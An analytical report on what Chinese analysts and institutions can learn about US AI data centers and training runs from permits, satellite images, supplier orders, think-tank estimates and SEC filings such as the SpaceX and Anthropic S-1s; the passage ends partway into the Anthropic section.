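# What China Can See of US Frontier AI Training and Data Center Construction

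## What there is to see in an AI buildout

Companies train artificial intelligence models and run them for customers in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialized chips. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, where companies build these data centers largely in the open. Listed companies tell their shareholders what they spend, local governments put permits online, and satellite operators sell photographs of the sites. The European Sentinel-2 satellite supplies coarser images for free. China has a large AI industry of its own, and its analysts and officials can read the same filings and permits as anyone else. What they can learn matters for the rivalry between the two countries. It would also matter if the two agreed to slow down, since each would want to know whether the other had done so.

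Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*, a November 2026 analysis by a company that sells data on the industry, put US data centers of all kinds at 65 gigawatts (GW) in operation and another 58 GW under construction. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes free estimates of AI chips, data centers and models, tracks only sites with AI hardware. In late 2026 it covered 96 of them, most in the United States, with a combined capacity of 19.6 GW. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the International Energy Agency, which also uses satellite images, counted 93 large AI sites worldwide that grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years.

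Visibility means how accurately an outsider can establish what a country or company has built, is building or is training. It helps to split it into four layers, because an outsider can do well on one and badly on the next:

- **Hardware:** how much computing equipment exists, and how much is on the way.
- **Users:** which company's models run on it.
- **Training runs:** which model a developer is training at the moment, and on what scale.
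- **Methods:** the model designs, the choice of data and the training procedures that a developer applies.

Cause and effect link the layers. Dollars buy chips and buildings, and the chips draw power. The amount of computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed the work achieves, and the length of the run. Methods determine how good a model that computation produces.

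### Hardware: dollars, megawatts and chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. (The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because a TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The conversion is based on data sheets and leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter when a model is answering users. It can therefore mislead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

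The other common measure is electrical power, which can mean either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, meaning the chips, the servers around them, the network and the storage. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Stargate Abilene is a Texas campus where OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses chips owned by the software and cloud company Oracle. When two of its buildings were operating, Epoch AI put its IT power at 206 megawatts (MW) and its total facility power at 288 MW, which is 40% higher. Comparing one site's IT power with another's total facility power therefore introduces an error of about that size.

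IT power can be used to estimate the number of chips and the capital cost. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a standard factor of 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the network. So 100 MW of IT power feeds roughly 57,000 such chips. Epoch AI also assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, those first two Abilene buildings cost about $7.8 billion. The same record lists them at about 255,000 H100-equivalents.

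An outsider who knows any one of these quantities can therefore estimate the others, so three published numbers about a site may rest on a single observation. For example, Epoch AI computed the $7.8 billion from the 206 MW, which means the first figure is not independent evidence for the second.

Converting power to computing capacity also depends on knowing which chips a site uses. The largest AI site by power is in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Epoch AI puts it at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has less power, at 946 MW, but 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt. Someone who knew only the power of the two sites would have wrongly concluded that New Carlisle had more computing capacity. New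 Carlisle's use of Amazon's own Trainium chips probably explains most of the difference.

Even so, the errors at this layer are modest. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In its data on worldwide chip sales, the top of most 90% confidence intervals is about twice the bottom. The bigger gaps are in coverage and timing. The data center database covers an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%), and many of the missing sites are presumably small. Chips also take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

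### Users: whose models run on the chips

A finished building gives little sign of who is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count. The five best-equipped developers of frontier models, the models at or near the highest capability reached so far, probably used less than half of it. (Those five are OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta.) Advertising systems, smaller developers and ordinary cloud customers probably used much of the rest.

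The terms on which a lab rents a site are often secret. Epoch AI can name an owner for 86 of the 96 sites it tracks but a user for only 71, and it grades each name as confident, likely or speculative. A site's location doesn't reliably show who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so a machine in Ohio may serve a customer on another continent. Tenants can also change. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor. Such a deal need not alter the roof, cooling equipment or substation, so outsiders learn of it when someone discloses it.

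Estimating a developer's total computing capacity across all its sites is harder still, but possible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. DeepMind's interval is wider largely because of what the two companies chose to publish. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which leaves open how DeepMind and Google's other products split the rest.

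A developer's total computing capacity covers several activities. OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and development and inference (answering users). Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of the research and development capacity went to experiments, and only a minority to final training runs. So an outsider who knew OpenAI's total computing capacity exactly would still have to guess how much of it was training the next model.

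### Training runs: chips multiplied by time

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. When an outsider knows the hardware, the calculation is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and utilization in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%. An H100 can in theory perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilization it performs about 800 trillion.

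Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through a simple case from 2020, when OpenAI said that training the large version of its ImageGPT model had taken roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work one Nvidia V100 chip would do in 2,500 days. A V100 has a theoretical speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilization of 30%, 2,500 days of work comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The most important input, the number of chip-days, came from the developer.

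An outsider can try the same estimate for the two Abilene buildings. If OpenAI had put all 255,000 H100-equivalents on one training run for 90 days at 40% utilization, the run would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with a range of 1.2 to 2.0 × 10²⁷ for utilization between 30% and 50%. That would be around three times the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, xAI's Grok 4, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶. If the run had instead used half the chips for 30 days, while the other half served ChatGPT users, it would have used 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half as much as Grok 4. An outsider could not tell the two cases apart from a photograph of the buildings. From the hardware, an outsider can estimate only the maximum size of a run, which may be many times larger than the actual size.

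Analysts can also estimate training compute without knowing the hardware. For the usual kind of language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, times the number of passes over that data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained once on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method where the details are available because it doesn't require guessing utilization. The method is of little help when a closed lab, one that sells access to its models without releasing their weights, discloses neither the parameter count nor the token count.

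Estimates of training compute therefore have wider error bands than estimates of a building's power, where the usual error was a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI sorts its compute estimates into three grades, which it expects to be right within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. The last grade is for cases where outsiders have only plausible ranges for the training time and the hardware. It includes GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, whose estimate rests on secondhand reports. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so an error of a factor of 31 in either direction is equivalent to about two years of progress.

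### Why the hardware leaves traces and the methods leave few

A large data center is hard to build quietly because it involves so many other parties. Land clearing is visible from orbit. The backup generators burn diesel, so in the United States they normally need an air quality permit, and the permit application may list their number and size. The grid operator has to plan for the load. Contractors advertise their projects, lenders want collateral, and a publicly listed owner has to report its spending to shareholders. These records would be hard to suppress because each serves someone with a stake in the project.

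Methods involve none of this. A better way to filter training data, or to reward a model for correct reasoning, is recorded in code and internal documents and known to perhaps a few dozen people. The lab needs no permit for it and does not have to file anything with anyone. The method can still get out if the lab publishes it, an employee leaves with it or somebody steals it.

The finished model is the one trace that every successful method leaves, but it is an ambiguous sign of how much compute went into training. When nothing else is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to infer the new model's compute from its score. The estimate is more reliable when the new model's methods are about as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve. For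 the leading models of 2024, the fit used only models at least roughly as efficient as Llama 3, Meta's open model family of that year. If a lab finds a method that gets the same score from half the compute, a rival who relies on the score will estimate twice the compute the lab used. A jump in performance could come from a bigger training run or a better method, and an outside observer cannot tell which from the score alone.

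The order of the layers doesn't always hold. A developer can announce the size of a training run, and outsiders learned more from OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity than they could have from many satellite images. But these disclosures are voluntary, and a company that stops making them will still need a substation.

### Available, used, believed

Three claims about China are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that a piece of information was available to it, that someone there used it, and that its decision-makers believed it.

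Availability is easier to establish than use. Epoch AI releases its chip data for free under a license that lets anyone copy and redistribute it, which is enough to show that a Chinese analyst could have the data, but not that any has opened the file. Evidence of use would be something like a Chinese think tank report that cites the estimate or repeats a distinctive figure from it. Even that would only show use by the report's author, and perhaps the author's institution, not by the Chinese state.

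It is even harder to show that Chinese officials and analysts believe the American figures they read. An official may discount a figure because he thinks US companies exaggerate their plans to impress investors. An analyst may quote the most alarming figure he can find to support a request for more domestic funding, whether or not he believes it. Evidence of belief would be a budget, procurement decision or internal document that makes sense only if the people who produced it accepted the figure as true, and governments seldom publish those.

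The absence of a public Chinese citation to a Texas permit file is also weak evidence that nobody in Beijing has read it, because intelligence services do not publish their sources.

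## Who in China studies the US buildout, and what they conclude

Chinese think tanks, banks and business writers publish on the US buildout, some for ministries and others for investors. Much of what they write contains American figures. Chinese companies that sell equipment to US data centers also learn about the buildout from their customers.

### The state's open-source collectors

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have done much of the public research on how China gathers foreign technology. Hannas and Chang (2019) describe a program, in place since shortly after 1949, that sends students abroad, invites foreign experts, runs technology outreach offices inside ministries and monitors the world's scientific literature around the clock.

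CSET estimates that some 100,000 people work in Chinese science and technology intelligence, including collectors, analysts and field operatives. They work in separate but interlocking organizations under central direction. The system rests on statutes dating to 1958, and it supported China's development of nuclear weapons. American agencies mostly use open-source intelligence, which comes from lawfully available material, to support their classified reporting. In China, according to CSET, it is the source of first resort, and top leaders rely on it for national decisions. The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence", so a Chinese analyst who compiled a digest of Texas building permits might not distinguish library work from intelligence work.

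The headcount of 100,000 covers every field of science and technology, and how many of those people follow AI data centers is unknown. CSET also had a reason to stress how capable the Chinese system is, because it used the study to recommend that Washington set up its own analysis center. In a remark to Bloomberg that CSET reproduces, Hannas called open-source gathering arguably the "most benign aspect" of China's effort.

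*China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) describes "science and technology diplomats" at Chinese embassies and consulates in 52 countries. These diplomats monitor technological breakthroughs in the host country and look for investment opportunities for Chinese firms, on behalf of China's science ministry.

CCID, a think tank under China's industry ministry, publishes a numbered series of foreign reports in Chinese translation. CCID's *2025 年美国半导体产业现状* (2025) translates a review of the American chip industry that the US Semiconductor Industry Association released in July 2025. The translators say they hope it will help China's "relevant departments". *2025 年关键与新兴技术指数报告* (2025) translates a Harvard index of national technological strength, and *2024年全球未来产业发展指数报告* (2025) translates a consultancy's ranking of countries in future industries. The series went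 from number 694 on June 16 to number 712 on September 8, or three issues every two weeks. The Commerce Ministry hosts copies of all three translations on one of its servers, so the audience probably extends beyond the industry ministry.

Universities can be faster. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) summarized Stanford's 423-page AI Index three days after its release.

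The CCID translations are good evidence that Chinese institutions read American reports and pass them on to officials, but weaker evidence about data centers, because they cover whole industries and national rankings. The best source for an official Chinese estimate of US computing power is a different think tank.

### How CAICT counts American computing power

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also belongs to the industry ministry. Since 2021 it has published reports that estimate the computing power of China, the United States and the world in exaflops (EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second). CSET, a US think tank, has translated the first report into English.

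The method, which CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) sets out, is a sum over the last six years:

computing power = Σ (servers shipped in a year × average computing power of a server that year)

CAICT calculates computing power separately for ordinary servers and AI servers, then adds supercomputers from the public TOP500 ranking. The server shipment numbers come from IDC and Gartner, two American market research companies. The Chinese state's best-known estimate of US computing power therefore starts from American commercial data and did not require satellite imagery.

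CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a "blue book" from January 2025, applies the same formula to data for 2023. The two editions give very different pictures:

| | Data for 2021 | Data for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| World, all computing | 615 EFLOPS | 1,397 EFLOPS |
| World, AI computing | 232 EFLOPS | 875 EFLOPS |
| US share, all computing | 34% | 41% |
| China's share, all computing | 33% | 31% |
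| US share, AI computing | 28% | 43% |
| China's share, AI computing | 45% | 33% |

These shares mean that American AI computing grew from about 65 to 376 exaflops in two years, while China's grew from 104 to 289. The 2025 edition states that the United States has overtaken China in AI computing and that its overall lead is growing.

The earlier result is hard to believe. It implies that China had 60% more AI computing power than the United States in 2021, when Google had been building its own AI chips for years. A count of server shipments may miss machines that the largest cloud companies design for themselves. Still, the 2022 edition came out that November, a month after Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. An official who relied on it would have thought that China was starting from a lead.

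Dividing CAICT's exaflops by the speed of an H100 doesn't give a figure comparable to Epoch AI's chip counts, mainly because chips run at different speeds depending on how many bits they use for each number. CAICT states its totals in FP32, or 32-bit arithmetic, and describes its AI figures as "converted" to that standard. AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is much faster. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion FP32 operations per second on its general-purpose circuits, but about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the circuits built for AI.

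The number of H100s equivalent to 376 EFLOPS of American AI computing depends on the speed assumed for each chip. At 67 trillion operations per second, it would be 5.6 million. If one 32-bit operation instead counts as two 16-bit operations, an H100's speed is 500 trillion, and the number would be only 750,000. The two results differ by a factor of more than seven, much larger than the errors in Epoch AI's hardware estimates.

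CAICT also counts different machines. It counts 1.14 million AI servers in China over six years and 289 EFLOPS of AI computing, or about 254 trillion operations per second per server. A server with eight H100s would deliver twice that even at the slow FP32 rate. The average machine in the Chinese total is evidently much weaker than anything a frontier lab would train on, and many are probably old or meant only for running small models. The six-year total includes every server shipped, whether or not it has been installed.

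Chinese official figures don't agree with each other either. The blue book puts China's computing equipment at 435 EFLOPS in 2023, but also repeats an industry ministry total of 230 EFLOPS for the country's data centers. For AI computing alone, the ministry's figure at the end of 2024 was 90 EFLOPS, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). IDC (2025), in a report with the Chinese server maker Inspur, gave 725 EFLOPS for the same year. One quarter later, the ministry's figure was 748 EFLOPS, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). An eightfold increase in hardware in three months is implausible, so the ministry had most likely switched from counting 32-bit operations to counting 16-bit ones.

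More recent figures specify the unit. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao 2026) reports the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS in FP16, the second largest in the world. That converts to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 10% to 13% of the 12 to 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were then in operation worldwide. The Chinese government's own FP16 figure therefore implies a much smaller Chinese share than CAICT's 33%. It is close to the 15% that *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) attributes to Epoch AI, which gives the United States about 70%.

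CAICT may be moving toward measuring AI infrastructure by power, as American companies do. The preface to its *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026) says that AI infrastructure has entered a "gigawatt-level" stage of competition. Power is a better measure than FP32 exaflops for comparing CAICT's work with Western estimates of individual sites.

### Brokers, banks and the business press

Chinese investors have a reason to follow American AI spending. When Microsoft or Meta raises its capex (spending on buildings and equipment), some of the increase goes to suppliers listed in Shenzhen or Shanghai, so Chinese brokers who cover those suppliers have to read American earnings calls. East Money, a large Chinese financial portal, hosts the CAICT blue book and the IDC report as free downloads, so retail investors can find the official comparison with the United States.

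State banks do similar work. Xu (2025), in *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议*, compares American and Chinese AI for the Bank of China's research series and offers policy advice. The cover lists three circulation classes (public, bank-wide and internal reference material) and marks the study with the single asterisk of a public report. The bank's researchers therefore also have channels for work that outsiders never see, some of which may deal with the same subject.

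The most pointed Chinese analysis of US capex comes from a non-state source, the Jinduan Research Institute, which writes about business. In 2025 it published an essay arguing that China's internet giants were becoming marginal in AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding presented the essay in English in his translation newsletter, ChinAI, in an issue titled *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*. According to the essay, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had spent 5.36 trillion yuan on capex over five years, against 630 billion yuan for seven leading Chinese internet companies. The ratio widened from 6 to 1 in 2020 to 10 to 1 in 2024.

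The American half of this comparison is easy to assemble from published accounts. The Chinese half is seriously incomplete because its seven companies include the video app Kuaishou but not ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Ding and several Chinese commenters found the choice odd. ByteDance may have been left out because it is not publicly listed and doesn't publish the same accounts, but including it would narrow the gap.

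Other numbers in the essay are less reliable. It says that 78% of US companies have adopted AI, compared with no more than 15% of Chinese companies. Ding traced the first figure to a McKinsey survey but found no source for the second, or for the essay's claim that American AI models had over a billion weekly users and Chinese models about 70 million. He places the essay in a genre he calls "techlore", in which nationalist bloggers tell the story of the tech industry as an epic. It had 80,000 views within days on Huxiu, a well-known business site, so the American spending figures reached a Chinese audience, but it is unclear whether that audience included anyone who sets policy.

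### What suppliers learn from their orders

Some Chinese companies know about the American buildout before the press does. Innolight and Eoptolink, both listed in Shenzhen, make optical modules, plug-in parts that convert electrical signals to light for fiber cables and back. Foxconn Industrial Internet, a Shanghai-listed subsidiary of Taiwan's Hon Hai, assembles AI servers and complete racks. All three sell to American cloud companies or to companies that equip them.

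Part of this information is public. Chinese companies' annual reports divide revenue by product and region, and manufacturers report how many units they made, sold and kept in stock. The reports also give the five largest customers' combined share of sales, without having to name them. "Overseas" revenue combines the United States with all other foreign markets. An analyst can see from these reports that demand for fast modules is growing, but would struggle to say how much of that growth comes from the United States.

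The companies themselves know more. An order specifies the module type, quantity and delivery date, and a manufacturer needs it months ahead to buy components. Suppose Chinese makers receive orders for one million 800-gigabit-per-second modules, all for H100 clusters. How many chips would those modules connect?

- **From the chip to the first switch:** Each H100 has a 400-gigabit network link, so the switch end of that link takes half of an 800-gigabit module. (The chip end takes a smaller module, which is not part of this order.)
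- **From one layer of switches to the next:** If each layer passes on the full bandwidth of the one below, every chip needs half a module at both ends of the connection, or one module in total.

A network with two layers of switches therefore needs 1.5 modules per chip, so the million modules would connect about 667,000 chips. A network with three layers needs 2.5 modules per chip, so they would connect 400,000.

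The choice between two and three layers of switches depends on the size of the cluster. With 64-port switches, two layers can connect at most 2,048 chips, while three can connect 65,536. A large training run on that hardware needs three layers, but a site that only answers users can divide its chips into smaller groups and use two. An analyst therefore has to know what the chips are for in order to count them, which is a problem if the count is meant to help determine their purpose.

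Other details also change the estimate. If short copper cables connect the chips to the first switch, the same order is enough for 500,000 chips in a three-layer network. Some newer AI chips have 800-gigabit links and would need six of these modules each, which reduces the number to about 167,000, although each of those chips is also much faster than an H100. Customers buy spares and may order too much when parts are scarce. They also buy from American and other manufacturers, so estimating the total from one company's orders requires a guess at its market share.

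A company that assembles racks can count chips more easily. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, so an order for 1,000 of these racks means 72,000 chips, and the company doesn't have to guess about the network. But Foxconn Industrial Internet is one of several assemblers, so it too sees only its own share of the orders.

Orders are most useful for timing and totals. They are little help in working out where the equipment will end up, because modules often go first to a server factory or to Nvidia, which resells them with its own systems. They also don't show who will use the equipment or for what, since a buyer such as Microsoft has no reason to tell a rack's assembler what will run on it.

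It is unknown whether the Chinese state collects any of this. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work, so an agency could ask a supplier for its order book, but there is no public evidence that any agency has done so.

### An unbridgeable gap, a bubble, or a case for efficiency

Chinese writers draw different conclusions from the same American spending. Jinduan reaches the gloomiest one, that the United States is building a lead China won't be able to close. It argues that the advantage of having data centers compounds, because more computing power attracts more users, and those users make it harder for late competitors to catch up, as happened with search engines. State institutes also treat computing power as a source of national strength, though in more hopeful language. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2025) calls the "computing power economy" a strategic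 fulcrum for reshaping national competitiveness.

Jinduan blames Chinese companies' low spending on their priorities and dismisses US export controls as an excuse. In 2024 Tencent spent 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayment, more than double its capex. By contrast, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, told the outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

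By Jinduan's figures, American companies were already spending six times as much as Chinese companies in 2020, two years before the main chip controls, so the controls cannot have created the gap. But they may have helped widen it. The ratio had reached ten by 2024, and a company that can't buy the best chips will naturally spend less on data centers. Jinduan concedes that unreliable supply makes long-term investment difficult, but thinks this explains only a small part of the shortfall.

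A second reading is that the Americans are spending too much. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, told a conference in Hong Kong in March 2025 that he saw the beginnings of a bubble, with companies building data centers before they had customers for them. The McKinsey survey behind Jinduan's adoption figure gives this view some support. As Ding points out in a footnote, more than 80% of the companies surveyed reported no material contribution to earnings from generative AI.

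A month earlier, Tsai's own company, Alibaba, had promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which suggests that he doubted American prices and plans more than he doubted AI. The bubble argument is also about profits rather than capability. If it turned out to be right, shareholders would lose money, but the chips would still be there, and someone could buy them cheaply and train models on them. A bubble would therefore not necessarily reassure a Chinese official worried about American capability.

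The third reading is that China can get by with fewer chips if it uses them better. This view became popular in early 2025, after DeepSeek matched much more expensive American models in some respects. IDC and Inspur describe DeepSeek's work as a new approach to innovation under limited computing power, but they do not conclude that China needs less computing power. They argue that more computation still produces better models, and that cheaper AI attracts so many new users that total demand rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Inspur has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells servers, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

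Efficiency is also a difficult way to catch up because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and an American lab that adopts them gets the same improvement on far more chips. The argument for efficiency works better for a country that mainly wants AI to be good enough for its factories and offices. CAICT's *云计算产业发展研究报告(2026 年)* (2026) leans toward this view when it presents public cloud services as a way to spread scarce high-end computing across society. The China Communications Industry Association's *全球重点区域算力竞争态势分析报告（2025年）* (2025), written for policymakers and companies, likewise measures the competition by energy supply, applications and talent as well as hardware. These broader measures may appeal partly because China looks stronger on some of them than it does on chips.

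It is not publicly known which of these readings China's leaders share. Xu's Bank of China study quotes Xi Jinping calling AI a "strategic technology" that will lead a new industrial transformation, which shows that he considers AI important but not how large he thinks the American lead is. CSET found that leaders rely on open-source intelligence, but that doesn't show which reports reach them, or in what form. The source would make a large difference. A leader briefed from CAICT's 2025 blue book would have been told that the United States had 1.3 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's estimate of the two countries' shares puts the ratio near five, and its more recent data explain only part of the difference.

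## Securities filings and spending guidance

The American half of Jinduan's spending comparison was easy to assemble because US law requires listed companies to publish their accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, posts them on EDGAR, a free website that requires no registration. In 2026 SpaceX and Anthropic, which both train frontier models, also filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. In their filings, both companies disclosed a good deal that they had not made public before.

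### What companies must publish, and when

A large listed company files an annual report (Form 10-K) within 60 days after its financial year ends, and a quarterly report (Form 10-Q) within 40 days after each of the first three quarters. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts. If something important happens in between, such as a major contract outside the company's ordinary business, the company generally has four business days to file a current report (Form 8-K). Anyone following the AI buildout therefore gets new figures about every three months.

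A company's cash flow statement gives its capex, which is money already spent. The notes to its accounts cover leases, including those signed for unfinished buildings, and purchase obligations, which are commitments to buy goods and services. These can precede capex by years, but companies usually report them as totals, without naming the site or the supplier.

Executives also give investors capex guidance, a forecast of how much the company will spend, usually on a conference call on the day of the results. No rule requires this guidance, but under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that gives important information to some investors has to give it to all of them, so in practice guidance is public. The law is more lenient about guidance than about accounts. A listed company that labels a forecast as a forecast and warns what could go wrong is broadly protected from lawsuits if the forecast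 turns out to be wrong.

A private company doesn't have to file any of this with the SEC until it wants to sell shares to the public. It then files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, whose main part is a prospectus describing the company's business, finances and risks. The company can first submit drafts confidentially, but it has to publish them and the S-1 at least 15 days before its executives start presenting the offering to investors. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of March 30, is marked "strictly confidential" on its cover but is now public.

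Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and the legal protection for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. So a Chinese analyst has good reason to trust a number in an S-1 more than one from an interview.

### Capex guidance is not an AI budget

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, give the most closely watched guidance. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion or so of capex for the year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, by the Financial Times' count. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. The companies would normally give firm figures for 2027 with their full-year 2026 results, in late January and early February 2027.

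These totals include much besides AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and its annual report separates out investment in its cloud division but not the part of that investment that goes to AI. Alphabet and Meta use some of their chips to choose which advertisements and videos to show people. The totals are also worldwide, and all four companies build outside the United States.

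The companies also report their spending differently. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its annual figure covers a different period from the others. Some companies include equipment acquired under finance leases, which work like a purchase on credit, while others report only cash payments. Timing is also a problem, because a company may pay for land and electrical equipment years before the chips arrive.

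Epoch AI assumes that AI data centers cost $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that cost, the $725 billion in spending guidance would pay for at most 19 GW, or 14 GW if a quarter of the money went to other things. An outsider has to guess the split, and every ten percentage points of error changes the estimate by nearly 2 GW.

Adding an AI lab's chip rental commitments to its cloud provider's capex would count the same chips twice. For example, when Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Amazon reports the purchase as capex, and Anthropic reports the rent as an expense over the following years.

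### SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and published its S-1 in May. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 3, the company divides its capex by business:

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Connectivity (Starlink) | $4.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Space | $3.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
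| Total | $20.7 billion | $10.1 billion |

AI's share rose from 61% to 76%, though the AI business here includes the social network X. The hyperscalers' guidance does not give this kind of split.

SpaceX says its two Memphis sites, Colossus and Colossus II, have a combined "compute power" of about 1.0 GW. An analyst estimating capacity from spending would have arrived at about half that, because at Epoch AI's assumed cost, SpaceX's $20.4 billion of AI capex over 15 months would pay for 0.54 GW of IT power.

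The gap has several likely causes. The sum leaves out 2024, when xAI opened the first Colossus. SpaceX leases some of its computing equipment instead of buying it, and it claims to build more cheaply than its competitors. The 1.0 GW may also be total facility power, in which case the IT power would be about 0.7 GW, assuming the 40% overhead that Epoch AI found at Abilene. An estimate based on capex alone would still have been too low.

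The filing also contains a rare public statement about a training run in progress. SpaceX writes that Grok-5 is "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", a site that satellites also photograph. This gives the model, the place and a date on which the run was under way, but not the number of chips, the start date or the expected length, so the size of the run remains unknown. SpaceX also expects its next generation of models to grow toward multiple trillions of parameters, which is too vague to use in a calculation.

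The most detailed disclosure is about a contract with a competitor, Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent about 325,000 Nvidia AI chips (GPUs) across both Memphis sites. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. SpaceX could hardly have left the contract out, because it is worth $3.75 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's whole AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter.

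With both a price and a quantity, an outsider can calculate the rent per chip. A month has about 730 hours, so Anthropic is paying about $5.27 per GPU-hour. SpaceX doesn't give the chip models alongside the count, so the price per H100-equivalent hour is less certain. It would be $5.27 if every chip were an H100, but $2.11 if the average chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

The first public version of the filing probably did not give the number of GPUs. In cachecow's *SpaceX S-1*, a Hacker News thread, a commenter quotes a passage from the May filing that gives the monthly price but not the number of GPUs. Anyone who read only that version could not have worked out the rent per GPU.

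The contract also makes it harder to estimate how many chips are training Grok 5. Anthropic was using part of the hardware at the two sites, but SpaceX does not say how much of that part was at Colossus II. After the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX says it could move the capacity back to its own projects if needed. The number of chips at Colossus II is therefore only an upper limit on the number training Grok 5.

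An author writing for Chinese readers as Rubble Villager published a full translation of the prospectus summary the day after the filing appeared, Beijing time. The summary includes the AI capex, the 1.0 GW figure and the sentence about Grok 5. The translation is evidence that the filing was used as well as available, but it doesn't show that any official read it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It made the filing public on October 26 and amended it on November 10. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company's announcements before the public filing showed computing commitments of a little over $180 billion. The S-1 showed several times as much.

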